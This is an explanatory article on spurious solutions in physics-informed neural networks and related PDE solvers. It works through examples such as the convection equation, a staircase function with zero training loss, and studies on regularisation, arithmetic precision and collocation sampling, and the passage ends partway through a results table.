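# Spurious solutions from approximate training objectives in scientific machine learning

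## What is being minimised, and what counts as a spurious solution?

Scientific machine learning applies machine-learning models, mostly neural networks, to physics and engineering problems that researchers would otherwise solve by conventional simulation. Many of these problems take the form of a partial differential equation (PDE), which relates a function of several variables to its own rates of change. PDEs describe the temperature in a metal plate and the air pressure around a wing, for example. To solve one with a neural network, a researcher chooses a numerical measure of how badly a candidate function does, then adjusts the network until that measure is small. Because the measure is only a stand-in for the problem, a network can make it small without solving the problem. The resulting function is then a spurious solution.

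The best-known method of this kind is the physics-informed neural network (PINN). De Ryck and Mishra (2024), in *Numerical analysis of physics-informed neural networks and related models*, trace the idea to Dissanayake and Phan-Thien in 1994 and Lagaris, Likas and Fotiadis in 1998. Raissi and Karniadakis gave it its name and modern form in work published in 2018 and, with Perdikaris, in 2019. A PINN takes a place and a time as input and returns a value, such as a temperature. It needs no examples of correct solutions because the equation supplies the training signal. This is much of its appeal, since examples have to come from experiments or from the simulations one hoped to avoid.

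### The convection equation

The convection equation describes something that a steady flow carries along, like dye in a stream. In one dimension, with a flow speed of 50, it reads

$$u_t + 50\,u_x = 0, \qquad 0 \le x \le 2\pi,\quad 0 \le t \le 1.$$

Here $u(x,t)$ is the amount of dye at place $x$ and time $t$, $u_t$ is its rate of change in time and $u_x$ is its slope in space. The equation alone has endlessly many solutions, because any profile that slides to the right at speed 50 without changing shape satisfies it. Two further requirements single one out. The initial condition $u(x,0) = \sin x$ fixes the profile at the start. The boundary condition $u(0,t) = u(2\pi,t)$ makes the problem periodic: whatever flows out at the right end comes back in at the left. The solution is

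$$u(x,t) = \sin(x - 50t).$$

Differentiation confirms this: the time derivative is $-50\cos(x-50t)$, the space derivative is $\cos(x-50t)$, and fifty times the second cancels the first. The wave travels a distance of 50 in one unit of time, which is almost eight trips around the domain.

*Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks* (Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues, 2021) showed that PINNs get this equation, with the same initial profile, almost entirely wrong at high speeds. The equation has been a common test case since.

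### The PINN loss

Write $u_\theta$ for the function that the network computes, where $\theta$ stands for all its adjustable parameters. Put $u_\theta$ into the left-hand side of the equation, and whatever is left over is the residual:

$$r_\theta(x,t) = \frac{\partial u_\theta}{\partial t} + 50\,\frac{\partial u_\theta}{\partial x}.$$

For the exact solution the residual is zero everywhere. The derivatives come from automatic differentiation, in which software applies the chain rule to every arithmetic operation in the network and so obtains them exactly, up to rounding error. Training then minimises a loss with one term for each requirement:

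$$L(\theta) = \frac{\lambda_r}{N_r}\sum_{i=1}^{N_r} r_\theta(x_i,t_i)^2 \;+\; \frac{\lambda_b}{N_b}\sum_{j=1}^{N_b}\big(u_\theta(0,t_j)-u_\theta(2\pi,t_j)\big)^2 \;+\; \frac{\lambda_0}{N_0}\sum_{k=1}^{N_0}\big(u_\theta(x_k,0)-\sin x_k\big)^2.$$

The first sum is the mean squared residual over $N_r$ sampled places and times, called collocation points. The second measures the mismatch between the two ends, and the third the mismatch with the initial profile. The weights $\lambda$ set how much each term counts. Andersen and Matsubara (2026), in *PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting*, set them all to 1, as in the original PINN recipe. Wang, Sankaran and colleagues (2023), in *An Expert’s Guide to Training Physics-informed Neural Networks*, recompute them during training from the size of each term's gradient, so that no term dominates the others.

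A requirement that appears in the loss as a penalty is a soft constraint. The network can violate it, but doing so raises the loss. A hard constraint is built into the model so that no choice of parameters can violate it. For the periodic ends, one could feed the network $\sin x$ and $\cos x$ in place of $x$, which would make the second sum zero for any parameters. Krishnapriyan and colleagues warn that a soft constraint does not guarantee that the network obeys the governing equation, even with a large training set.

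The function $u = 0$ satisfies the equation exactly and its two ends match, but it misses the initial profile. The mean of $\sin^2 x$ is one half, so with all weights at 1 its loss is 0.5. Lowering $\lambda_0$ to 0.01 gives the same useless function a loss of 0.005, which is a reason to distrust any loss value reported without a reference value for comparison. Featureless functions like this one, which satisfy the equation but not the whole problem, are called trivial solutions.

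### What each replacement can lose

Getting from the stream to the finished network takes several substitutions, each of which can lose something different. An equation with its conditions replaces the physical problem. A continuous loss, which is an integral, replaces the equation. A sampled loss, which is a finite sum, replaces the integral, and the trained network replaces the function that would minimise the sum.

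The training loss measures how well the network satisfies the equation the modeller chose, so it cannot show that a coefficient is wrong. Suppose the stream moves at 50 and the modeller types 49. The ideal network learns $\sin(x-49t)$ and its loss is zero, but by $t=1$ it is a full radian out of phase, and the error reaches 0.96 on a wave of amplitude 1. *Silent Failures in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) tests this by perturbing the parameters of three PDE systems before training and comparing the results with a clean baseline. The networks with wrong parameters reached losses at or below the baseline's, but their solutions had large errors. The paper also proposes evaluating the trained network's residual over a range of parameter values to see where it is smallest. This recovers the value used in training, but it cannot show whether that value is correct, because the check uses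 no data from the real system.

The equation demands a zero residual at every point. The continuous loss asks for something that sounds equivalent, a zero integral of the squared residual over the whole domain, with similar integrals for the boundary and initial errors. At exactly zero the two do agree, at least for smooth functions. But training never reaches exactly zero, so what matters is how much solution error a small loss can hide. De Ryck and Mishra look for bounds of the form

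$$\mathcal{E} \le C\,\mathcal{E}_G^{\,\alpha},$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is the distance between the network and the true solution, $\mathcal{E}_G$ is the square root of the continuous loss, and $\alpha$ is a positive exponent. The stability constant $C$ is the factor by which a residual can grow into solution error, and it depends mainly on the PDE. For the convection equation it is harmless if the two ends match exactly: the error at any point is then the initial error plus the residual accumulated along the path that the flow took to get there. A low *continuous* loss would therefore mean a good solution here. A network that reports a low loss on this equation and is still badly wrong must have gone astray later, once sampling came in.

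A computer cannot evaluate a residual everywhere, so it estimates the integral with a weighted sum over chosen points, a procedure known as quadrature. For the simplest such rule, which uses the midpoints of a regular grid, De Ryck and Mishra give an error that shrinks like $N^{-2/d}$ for $N$ points in $d$ dimensions, with a prefactor that depends on the second derivatives of the integrand. The integrand is fixed in ordinary quadrature, but in a PINN it is the network's squared residual, which training keeps changing to lower the values at the sampled points. The sum places no limit on the residual between those points, so the prefactor can grow during training, which makes the usual guarantee much weaker than it looks.

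What remains is finding good parameters. The sampled loss is not a convex function of $\theta$, meaning that it can have many separate valleys, and gradient methods promise at best to reach the bottom of one. De Ryck and Mishra single out these training errors as a key bottleneck for the whole field. They combine the losses into one inequality:

$$\mathcal{E}^* \le C\Big(\mathcal{E}_G(\hat\theta) \;+\; 2\sup_{\theta}\big|\mathcal{E}_T(\theta)-\mathcal{E}_G(\theta)\big| \;+\; \mathcal{E}_T^* - \mathcal{E}_T(\hat\theta)\Big)^{\alpha}.$$

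$\mathcal{E}^*$ is the trained network's solution error, $\mathcal{E}_T$ is the square root of the sampled loss, and $\hat\theta$ is a set of parameters with a small continuous loss. Inside the bracket, the first term measures how well a network of this size could do at best. The supremum is the largest gap between sampled and continuous loss over every network the architecture can represent, and the last difference measures how far the optimiser fell short. The user normally sees only one quantity in this inequality, the final training loss $\mathcal{E}_T^*$.

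The inequality has no term for the choice of equation, so more points, a bigger network or a better optimiser will not correct the mistake of 49 for 50. Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a computation has solved its equations correctly, from validation, which checks that they are the right equations for the physical system. Yee's *Building Blocks for Reliable Complex Nonlinear Numerical Simulations* deals with verification. It explicitly sets aside any discrepancy between the PDE and the real physics, and examines only how well numerical schemes mimic the PDE. A well-trained network with the wrong flow speed would pass verification but fail validation.

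### Spurious solutions

A spurious solution is a function that scores well on the training objective but is not the solution of the physical problem. Further training on the same objective can improve the score without making the answer more accurate. This differs from ordinary inaccuracy, where a network may be one percent off but gets closer to the right function as its user adds points or trains longer.

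Failure to reduce the loss is a different problem, and a less dangerous one, because the user can see it. Andersen and Matsubara give a clear example with the Allen–Cahn equation, which models how a mixture separates into two phases. Their PINN trained badly in 32-bit arithmetic, but its losses at the training points and at separate test points were both high and stayed close together throughout. Switching to 64-bit arithmetic fixed the problem. On the convection equation, by contrast, they saw the training loss fall while the test loss stayed large.

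"Scores well" is an imprecise criterion. Andersen and Matsubara describe a training loss of around 0.1 on the convection equation as close to a global minimum. The zero function gets 0.5 without training and the true solution gets 0, so it isn't obvious that 0.1 is close. Krishnapriyan and colleagues attribute failures on the same equation to the optimiser getting stuck in a difficult loss landscape. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a low loss, and it would be easier to settle if papers reported the trivial solution's loss next to the trained network's.

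The term "spurious solution" is much older than PINNs. *Spurious Solutions in Driven Cavity Calculations* (1983) deals with a classic test problem, the flow in a box whose lid slides sideways. Discretising the steady flow equations on a mesh produces a system of nonlinear algebraic equations with many solutions. If the flow problem has only one solution, and one of the algebraic solutions lies close to it, the others are spurious.

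A smaller example shows how such a solution can arise. Sweby, Yee and Griffiths (1990), in *On Spurious Steady-State Solutions of Explicit Runge-Kutta Schemes*, studied the growth equation $u' = u(1-u)$, whose only steady states are 0 and 1. One scheme they studied, modified Euler, computes the slope at the current value, moves half a time step along it, and uses the slope there for the full step. With a time step of 1 and a starting value of $u = 3$, the first slope is $3 \times (1-3) = -6$, so half a step leads to 0, where the slope is zero. The full step is therefore zero, and the computation stays at 3 for ever, though 3 is not a steady state of the equation.

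The starting value doesn't have to be exact either, because nearby values converge to the spurious state at a step size that standard theory counts as stable. Sweby and colleagues thought users were unlikely to reach this particular state, since they normally start between 0 and 1. But the popular fourth-order Runge–Kutta scheme has a spurious state between 0 and 1, also at a step size within the stable range. Explicit Euler, the simplest scheme, has no spurious steady states of this sort. It starts to oscillate when its step is too large, so the user can at least see that something is wrong.

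The false state at 3 survives because the slope that decides the outcome is taken at a single sampled value, where it happens to be zero. A PINN can fail in the same way because its loss checks the equation only at collocation points, and it usually has far more freedom to fit those points without solving the equation elsewhere. Andersen and Matsubara's network for the convection equation, for example, has roughly 50,000 adjustable parameters and trains on 800 points. By 2021 the older term "spurious" was also being used for these newer solvers. *Variational Physics Informed Neural Networks* (2021) constructs by hand a "spurious" neural network whose PINN loss is exactly zero.

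### Other objectives

Some methods minimise something other than the squared residual. Those that use the weak form of the equation require it to hold on average against a set of test functions, which allows solutions with jumps, such as shock waves. The Deep Ritz method minimises an energy that is lowest at the solution.

Other models train only on data, and their objective is the error in predicting known solutions or measurements. Because this objective contains no equation, a model can match every training example and still break a physical law that the examples did not test. Objectives that combine data with an equation are also common. De Ryck and Mishra describe a heat problem in which the boundary is too hot for a sensor, so the boundary values are unknown. The loss keeps its residual term and adds a penalty for disagreeing with measurements from the interior.

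## How can the loss be zero at every training point while the solution is wrong?

A problem small enough to solve by hand shows how much can go wrong between collocation points. An ice bath holds one end of a thin metal rod at temperature zero, insulation covers the other end, and there is no heat source. Once the temperature $u$ has settled, it satisfies

$$-u''(x) = 0 \quad (0 < x < 1), \qquad u(0) = 0, \qquad u'(1) = 0.$$

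The equation makes $u$ a straight line, the insulated end makes its slope zero, and the cold end fixes its value at zero, so the true solution is $u = 0$.

Suppose a PINN trains on nine collocation points: 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. Here is a wrong answer with a perfect score, together with its first two derivatives:

$$u(x) = A\left[\frac{x}{10\pi} - \frac{\sin(10\pi x)}{(10\pi)^2}\right], \qquad u'(x) = \frac{A}{10\pi}\big[1-\cos(10\pi x)\big], \qquad u''(x) = A\sin(10\pi x).$$

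Both boundary conditions hold, since $u(0)=0$ and $\cos(10\pi)=1$. The sine in $u''$ is zero at every multiple of 0.1, so the residual is zero at all nine training points. The loss is therefore exactly zero for any $A$, but the size of the error depends on $A$. With $A = 50\pi$, the temperature at the insulated end is 5 instead of 0. The residual reaches about 157 midway between neighbouring points, and its mean square over the whole rod, which the continuous loss would measure, is about 12,300.

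The graph is a staircase with five steps, level at 0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on and steepest at 0.1, 0.3 and so on. The temperature rises by half a unit between neighbouring points. The residual depends only on the curvature, which is zero at all nine collocation points, even where the graph is steep. The graph shows the correct temperature for a different rod, one with heaters and coolers between the collocation points. The same construction works for any finite set of points, however they are spaced. If a smooth heat source $f$ is zero at all of them, the solution of $-u''=f$ with the same boundary conditions has zero loss. Its temperature at the insulated end is $\int_0^1 x f(x)\,dx$. If that integral is not zero, scaling up $f$ makes the error arbitrarily large.

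Even a small network can do this. *The Ill-Posed Foundations of Physics-Informed Neural Networks and Their Finite-Difference Variants* (Langer, 2026) gives a formula for a width at which a network with one hidden layer and a smooth activation function can match the value and derivatives of any smooth function at every training point. For the rod, there are 31 conditions to match: value, slope and curvature at nine points, and value and slope at the two ends. The formula gives 31 neurons, or 94 adjustable parameters. A network of that size can have zero loss and still put the insulated end at 5.

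Langer shows that for sufficiently wide networks, if a PINN loss has a minimiser, it has infinitely many, wherever the collocation points lie, and these can be arbitrarily far from the true solution. Langer also gives an example with only two neurons, for the equation $u' = a$ with a given starting value, whose solution is a straight line. One neuron supplies part of the slope from the start, and the other supplies the rest but switches on slightly late, before the first collocation point. From then on the slope is exactly right, but the line is too low by a constant. With $a=1$ and the first point at 0.1, that constant can be anything below 0.1. The error persists over the rest of the domain, and the later points don't reveal it because the equation fixes only the slope.

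### The three-neuron hat

The "spurious" network that Berrone, Canuto and Pintore build in *Variational Physics Informed Neural Networks* is for the same equation, $-u''=0$, with both ends at zero. The true solution is again zero. They use three ReLU neurons, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise:

$$w(x) = \frac{1}{h^2}\Big[\max(0,\,x-c+h) - 2\max(0,\,x-c) + \max(0,\,x-c-h)\Big].$$

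Here $c$ lies midway between two neighbouring training points and $h$ is less than half the gap. The graph is a triangular hat that rises from zero to a height of $1/h$ and returns to zero before the next point. Its value, slope and curvature are zero at every training point, so the loss is zero, but the area under the hat is always 1. With points 0.1 apart and $h = 0.04$, the hat is 25 high.

As evidence against ordinary PINNs the hat is weaker than it looks. A ReLU network consists of straight pieces, so its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kinks, and the residual of $-u''=0$ would be zero even at a point halfway up the hat. The staircase has no kinks and doesn't depend on this. The hat is better evidence about variational PINNs (VPINNs), which use the weak form. A VPINN multiplies the equation by a test function $v$ that is zero at both ends, then integrates by parts,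 so that the requirement becomes

$$a(u,v) = \int_0^1 u'(x)\,v'(x)\,dx = 0$$

for each $v$ in a finite list. Only first derivatives appear, which makes functions with kinks legitimate candidates. But a computer still has to estimate the integral from quadrature points, and the hat's slope is zero at all of them, so every estimate comes out as zero.

This defeats the standard stability guarantee for weak forms, the inf-sup condition. It requires a constant $\alpha > 0$ such that

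$$\alpha\,\|w\| \;\le\; \sup_{v}\frac{a(w,v)}{\|v\|} \qquad \text{for every candidate } w,$$

where $\|\cdot\|$ measures the size of a function and its slope together. In plain words, any candidate that is not zero must produce a response in at least one test function, and the response must be in proportion to the candidate's size. Small responses then guarantee a small error. The hat is large and its computed response is zero for every test function, so no positive $\alpha$ will do. A finite list of test functions gives a finite number of equations, and the network usually has more freedom than that.

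Berrone and colleagues restore the guarantee by removing the extra freedom. They evaluate the network only at the nodes of a mesh, fit a piecewise polynomial through those values, and compute the loss from the polynomial. A hat that fits between two nodes doesn't appear in the polynomial, while one that covers a node becomes a bump that slopes across whole mesh cells and changes the loss computed with the test functions. The method also returns the polynomial as its solution, so the network's values between nodes no longer matter.

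The polynomials have a known, finite number of degrees of freedom, so one can supply enough test functions to determine them. With linear test functions and a quadrature rule that is exact for cubics, Berrone and colleagues interpolate with polynomials of degree 4 on a mesh four times coarser than the test mesh. They prove that the error shrinks as a power of the mesh size. The proof assumes smooth data and a smooth solution, a fine enough mesh, a network large enough to approximate the solution well, and an optimiser that finds the global minimum. It also assumes that the two meshes satisfy the inf-sup condition.

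On the problem whose solution is zero, the plain VPINNs reached a loss of zero to machine accuracy, but their solutions were clearly nonzero on coarse meshes and improved only as the mesh became finer. The interpolated VPINNs were numerically zero on every mesh. However, the plain VPINN was usually more accurate when the true solution was smooth, while the interpolated version did better on a rougher solution of the kind that occurs near sharp corners. The plain version can therefore be accurate in practice, even though it lacks a guarantee.

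### The sampled loss can vanish while the continuous loss explodes

Doumèche, Biau and Boyer (2023), in *On the convergence of PINNs*, prove a stronger result for networks with the smooth tanh activation, the most common choice in PINNs. Their main example is the heat equation, $u_t = u_{xx}$, for a wire whose ends stay at temperature zero and whose initial temperature profile is bell-shaped. For any number and arrangement of collocation and boundary points, they construct a sequence of networks, with as few as four neurons per hidden layer, whose sampled loss tends to zero while the continuous loss tends to infinity.

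These networks have the right profile at time zero, drop to zero before the earliest collocation point, and stay there. A temperature of zero satisfies the heat equation and both end conditions, and the networks also match the initial profile, so every term of the sampled loss is small. In the convection example, by contrast, the zero function didn't match the initial profile, which added to its loss. If the drop takes a time $\delta$, the time derivative is roughly $1/\delta$ during the drop, so the integral of its square is also roughly $1/\delta$. Both this integral and the network's weights must grow without limit as the drop gets faster.

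Adding measurements to the loss doesn't rule out wrong solutions. In another example, an object slows down under friction, and the loss combines its equation of motion with noisy observations of its position. If at least two observations differ and the network is wide enough, some networks approach a step function. They pass through every observation, noise included, stay flat at the collocation points and jump between them.

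According to Doumèche and colleagues, the construction extends to any equation that holds wherever the candidate function is locally constant, including the convection, wave, Schrödinger, Maxwell and Navier–Stokes equations. The growth equation $u'=u$ does not qualify, since zero is the only constant that satisfies it, but Langer's non-uniqueness result doesn't need this property. Both results are about which networks exist, and experiments are needed to determine whether gradient descent reaches one of them.

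Since the bad networks need enormous weights, the obvious remedy is to penalise the weights. Doumèche and colleagues add $\lambda\|\theta\|^2$ to the loss (ridge regularisation). They first show that the size of the weights limits the size of the network's derivatives, which rules out arbitrarily sudden jumps between points. They then prove that, as the numbers of collocation and boundary points grow, minimising the penalised sampled loss also brings the continuous loss down to the lowest value the network can reach. The theorem assumes:

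- a tanh network with at least two hidden layers;
- boundary and initial data of limited steepness;
- a residual that is a polynomial in $u$ and its derivatives, with smooth coefficients, which covers Navier–Stokes;
- independent random collocation points, drawn uniformly from the domain;
- an optimiser that gets arbitrarily close to the global minimum;
- a penalty that shrinks slowly enough as the number of points $n$ increases.

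The penalty must shrink very slowly as the number of training points $n$ grows. For the Navier–Stokes equations and two hidden layers, the theorem prescribes $\lambda = n^{-1/116}$, which is still 0.89 with a million points and would need $10^{232}$ points to reach 0.01. The theorem therefore shows that a weight penalty works in the limit, but it doesn't give a useful setting for real computations, where such a large penalty would push the network towards small weights regardless of the equation. Doumèche and colleagues expect smaller penalties to be enough for particular equations, and suggest choosing the penalty by comparing the loss at the training points with the loss at fresh ones. The better evidence for practical use comes from experiments by Andersen and Matsubara, who report that a standard weight penalty removed the failures they studied, with fewer than 1,000 points.

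A small continuous loss still doesn't guarantee the right solution for every equation. One example is $x\,u'(x) = 0$ on $(-1,1)$ with $u(1)=1$. The only smooth solution is $u=1$, but a network can switch from $-1$ to $1$ ever more steeply at $x=0$. The factor $x$ is almost zero there, so the continuous loss tends to zero even though the network has the wrong sign on half the domain. To exclude such cases, Doumèche and colleagues add a penalty on the network's derivatives, up to an order somewhat higher than those in the equation. They prove that the network then converges to the true solution, but only for linear equations with a unique and sufficiently smooth solution. The proof first takes the number of points to infinity, then the width of the network, and finally takes the derivative penalty to zero.

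The weight penalty is still needed because the derivative penalty is also a sum over collocation points. Andersen and Matsubara penalise the gradient of the residual at each collocation point, which discourages narrow dips there. For the staircase with $A=50\pi$, that gradient has a magnitude of about 4,900 at all nine points, so the penalty would be very large. But replacing $\sin(10\pi x)$ in $u''$ with its cube and integrating twice with the same boundary conditions gives a function whose residual and residual gradient are both zero at every collocation point, while the temperature at the insulated end is still wrong.

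### Adding, moving and redrawing points

More training points make the wrong solutions harder to represent. With 100 gaps between points instead of 10, a staircase that ends at 5 needs a residual of about 1,570 in the gaps, ten times as large. A network needs larger weights to bend that sharply, and training has to move them further. Andersen and Matsubara's experiments with the wave equation are consistent with this. Earlier work had solved the equation on a grid of 10,201 points, but their unregularised network failed on one of 144.

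A modest number of points can be enough. *Hyperparameter selection for equation learning with biologically-informed neural networks* (2026) compares 10, 100 and 1,000 collocation points per training step, for networks that infer an unknown equation from data. Recovery of the unknown functions stopped improving at about 100 points. With 10 points, the equation term of the loss was lower than with 1,000, but the overall validation loss was worse. The paper's explanation is that a network can make the residual small at 10 points without satisfying the equation elsewhere. But the points change at every step, which makes them hard to memorise, so noise from such a small sample may explain just as much of the result.

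A fixed set of training points leaves the same gaps throughout training. If the points are redrawn at random, a staircase built for one set has a large residual at most points of the next. For a given network, the sampled loss averaged over many uniform draws equals the continuous loss. However, a small region of error can still take many batches to hit. If it occupies a thousandth of the domain, a batch of 100 random points has about a one in ten chance of including any point from it. This fits the results in *Adaptive Self-supervision Algorithms for Physics-informed Neural Networks* (2022), where uniform redrawing worked well with many points but poorly with few, especially when the solution had sharp, localised features.

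Adaptive methods use the residual to decide where to place the training points. *OpenPINN/PINO* (2026), an open-source framework, distinguishes residual-based adaptive refinement (RAR), which keeps the existing points and adds new ones where the residual is large, from residual-based adaptive distribution (RAD), which keeps the number of points fixed and redraws them with a density that follows the residual. In the staircase example, either method would place points midway between the old ones once it evaluated the residual there. *Adaptive Domain Decomposition for Finite Basis Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) reports better predictions with RAD, and *Provably Accurate Adaptive Sampling for Collocation Points in Physics-informed Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier comparisons in which RAD outperformed fixed uniform sampling. The 2025 paper also proves that placing points according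 to the residual's second derivatives gives a tighter bound on the quadrature error than an evenly spaced grid. All of these methods still evaluate the network at a finite number of points, so they can miss an error narrow enough to fall between them.

### Why classical methods mostly avoid this

A classical solver would solve the rod problem correctly. The finite difference method stores the temperature at the eleven points 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and replaces derivatives by differences between neighbouring values. The equations at the nine interior points require the values to lie on a straight line. The staircase satisfies them, since its values at these points are 0, 0.5, 1 and so on up to 5. It fails at the insulated end, where the difference between the last two values gives a slope of 5 instead of 0. With the two end conditions there are eleven equations for eleven unknowns,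 and their only solution is zero. A PINN computes a slope of exactly zero for the staircase at the insulated end, because automatic differentiation gives the derivative at the point itself without using neighbouring values.

The same idea works inside a neural network. Langer analyses PINNs that compute their residual from finite differences, and proves that if the discrete equations have a unique solution, every network with zero loss matches that solution at the grid points. The loss does not constrain the network between them. Feng, Shangguan and colleagues (2025), in *Integral regularization PINNs for evolution equations*, link neighbouring points in another way. They first trained an ordinary PINN on $u'=u$ from $t=0$ to $t=5$ with 40 evenly spaced points. The residuals at those points became small, but the relative error was 72%. They then added a loss term requiring the change in $u$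 across each short interval to equal the integral of its growth rate. With the same network and number of points, the error fell to 0.13%.

The finite element method protects against this because the user chooses the function space before the integration points. If the space consists of straight pieces between the nodes of a mesh, for example, no function in it can oscillate between the nodes. The user also knows in advance how many integration points are enough for polynomials of a given degree. With too few, a wrong solution can again go undetected. On a piece of length $h$, the parabola $x(h-x)$ vanishes at both ends and has zero slope in the middle, so a rule that samples the slope only at the middle gives the same result as for the zero function. A second integration point removes this ambiguity for every parabola.

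## Why do trained networks fail on simple equations?

A staircase or a three-neuron hat proves only that a bad network with zero loss exists, and gradient descent might never arrive at one. Most of the evidence about where training does end up comes from four equations in one space dimension. One is the convection equation with a flow speed of 50. The others, with the coefficients that Andersen and Matsubara use, are

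$$\text{reaction: } u_t = 5u(1-u), \qquad \text{wave: } u_{tt} = 4u_{xx}, \qquad \text{Allen-Cahn: } u_t = 0.0001\,u_{xx} + 5u - 5u^3.$$

Conventional solvers handle all four equations easily, but plain PINNs fail on them so often that researchers use these equations to test new methods. Comparison with the correct solutions shows that the networks are wrong, but researchers disagree about why.

### Hard landscapes and unequal terms

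Krishnapriyan and colleagues trained a PINN with four layers of 50 neurons on the convection equation at a range of speeds, with at least ten random seeds for each. They measured relative error, the size of the error divided by the size of the true solution, so the zero function has an error of 100%. The average error was 75% at a speed of 20, 90% at 30 and 96% at 40. The networks' output matched the wave only for a short time. The error on the reaction equation was 98%, and the output was close to zero everywhere, even at the earliest times.

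A network that is too small would also fail, so the researchers tested for this with curriculum training. They trained the network on the convection equation at a low speed, then used the resulting weights to start training at a slightly higher speed, and repeated this up to the target speed. The same architecture then reached an error of 2% at a speed of 30 and 5% at 40. They also tried time marching, which trains on a short time interval and uses the state at its end as the initial condition for the next. With intervals of 0.1, the error on the reaction equation fell from 98% to 7%. The error on the convection equation fell less, from 83% to 24% at a speed of 40.

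Krishnapriyan and colleagues attribute the failure to a difficult loss landscape. To support this, they plotted the loss around the trained network along the two directions of greatest curvature. At a speed of 1 the surface was fairly smooth, but at high speeds it was complicated and lopsided, and the optimiser appeared to be stuck in a local minimum with a very high loss. The plots are some evidence for their explanation, but the network has thousands of parameters, and a two-dimensional slice can't rule out a way down in other directions. The curriculum result proves that good parameters exist, but it doesn't settle the question either. Starting close to good parameters would help just as much if many parameter settings had a low loss and only some of them solved the equation.

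A stationary wave, $u = a\sin x$, shows why the optimiser might head for zero. Its residual is $50a\cos x$ and its two ends match, so its continuous loss is

$$L(a) = 1250\,a^2 + \tfrac12(1-a)^2.$$

At $a = 0.5$, the residual term pushes $a$ down with a slope of 1,250, while the initial condition pushes it up with a slope of 0.5. The loss is lowest at $a = 1/2501$, where the wave is almost flat. A network that hasn't yet learned to move the wave can therefore greatly lower its loss by flattening it.

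Perdikaris and Wang (2020), in *Understanding and mitigating gradient flow pathologies in physics-informed neural networks*, traced training failures to this kind of imbalance between the gradients of the loss terms. The 2023 training guide by Wang and colleagues adjusts the weights of the terms automatically to reduce it. But when Krishnapriyan and colleagues varied the weight of the residual term by hand on the convection equation, the error remained high. Lowering the weight simplified the loss surface, but the solutions no longer satisfied the equation.

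Weights can't correct an imbalance *within* a single term. Add a small ripple $\varepsilon\sin(kx+\omega t)$ to the true solution of the convection equation, and the mean squared residual becomes

$$\tfrac12\,\varepsilon^2(\omega + 50k)^2.$$

A ripple that travels with the flow has $\omega = -50k$ and adds nothing to the residual loss, so only the initial condition can remove it. A stationary ripple with $k=10$ adds 250,000 times $\varepsilon^2/2$. The loss is therefore very steep in some directions and almost flat in others, which numerical analysts call ill-conditioning. A plain gradient method needs steps small enough for the steepest direction, so it makes slow progress along the flat ones. Krishnapriyan and colleagues estimate that the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest grows like $(\beta N)^2$ for convection at speed $\beta$ on a grid of $N$ points, and like $(\nu N^2)^2$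 for diffusion with coefficient $\nu$.

Ill-conditioning can stall training even where there is no local minimum. On the wave equation, a standard optimiser can stall at a point from which a more powerful second-order method still lowers the loss. Better optimisers help, but they can't correct a loss that measures the wrong thing. *An Optimisation Framework for the Well-Conditioned Training of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) applies a well-conditioned optimiser to the chaotic Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, solving it over sixteen successive time intervals in 64-bit arithmetic. In the later intervals, the loss could still fall without a matching fall in the error, because each interval takes its starting values from the one before and the network was by then solving the right equation from slightly wrong initial values.

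### Too few digits

*FP64 is All You Need*, a 2025 conference paper, attributes these failures to low arithmetic precision. PINNs usually run on 32-bit numbers (FP32), which carry about seven significant digits, while 64-bit numbers (FP64) carry about sixteen. The standard optimiser for these problems, L-BFGS, stops once progress becomes negligible. Where the loss is nearly flat, the progress per step can be smaller than the rounding error of FP32, so L-BFGS stops even though the loss could still fall a long way. According to the paper, switching to FP64 was enough for plain PINNs to solve the equations, with no change to the architecture or the loss.

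This is strong evidence against the barrier that Krishnapriyan and colleagues inferred from their plots. If the same optimiser reaches the solution at higher numerical precision, it had stopped where the loss could still decrease. The paper describes three stages of training (unconverged, failed and successful), and the precision determines when training moves from one to the next.

However, the successful 64-bit runs used a dense grid of 10,201 (101 × 101) interior collocation points, so it is hard to know how much the precision contributed to their success.

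### Too few points

Andersen and Matsubara changed the number of training points. They trained a network with four layers of 128 neurons on convection at a speed of 50, in 32-bit arithmetic, using a grid of only 400 interior points and 200 points each for the initial condition and the boundary. During training, they computed a test loss on 10,000 random interior points and equally dense boundary and initial points, none of which influenced the weights. The training loss fell to about 0.1 while the test loss stayed large, and the network's output was zero over most of the domain.

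They then plotted the residual against time. Where it was large, it dipped at the collocation points and rose between them, as one would expect from a network that had fitted only its training points. They call this overfitting, the usual machine-learning term for a model that fits its training data but fails on new data. Feng and colleagues had used the same word a year earlier for their failed run on $u'=u$. In that run, the residual was large between the points before $t=0.5$, and the resulting error carried forward, so small residuals later did not correct it.

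The grid is coarse enough to allow overfitting. If it is 20 by 20, neighbouring times are about 0.05 apart. At any fixed place, the true wave completes a cycle every 0.126 time units, so training checks the equation fewer than three times per cycle.

The failure on the wave equation with 144 points is a cleaner test of the precision hypothesis because it happened in 64-bit arithmetic, which had been enough on the dense grid. The residual again had minima exactly at the collocation points, so higher precision is evidently not sufficient. The failure also doesn't seem to be due to the 144 points carrying too little information to determine the solution, because the network solved the equation when Andersen and Matsubara repeated the run on the same points with a penalty added to the loss.

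Their penalty acts on the slope of the residual. For the interior points, the loss becomes

$$\frac{1}{N_r}\sum_{i=1}^{N_r}\left[r_\theta(x_i,t_i)^2 + \frac{\lambda}{2}\left(\Big(\frac{\partial r_\theta}{\partial x}\Big)^2 + \Big(\frac{\partial r_\theta}{\partial t}\Big)^2\right)\right],$$

with the slopes taken at the same points, and the boundary and initial terms get similar additions. The idea goes back to a technique from 1992 called double backpropagation. One way to understand it is to imagine shifting a collocation point by a small random distance $\delta$ with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. Where the residual is almost zero, its average square after the shift is roughly

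$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r + \delta\,r')^2\big] = r^2 + \sigma^2 (r')^2.$$

With $\sigma^2 = \lambda/2$ this is the penalised loss. The penalty therefore has approximately the same effect as training on a small cloud of points around each collocation point. It also adds equations, since in two dimensions each interior point contributes three conditions instead of one, so 144 points give 432 conditions. Some of the benefit may come from this extra information, and a fairer comparison would give the plain PINN three times as many points.

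The method did very well on all four benchmarks when it used both 64-bit arithmetic and the penalty. The table gives relative root-mean-square errors, with the total number of training points in brackets.

| Equation | 64-bit, no penalty | 64-bit with gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Convection | 0.72% (10,403) | 0.00054% (800) |
| Reaction | 5.0% (10,403) | 0.0029% (456) |
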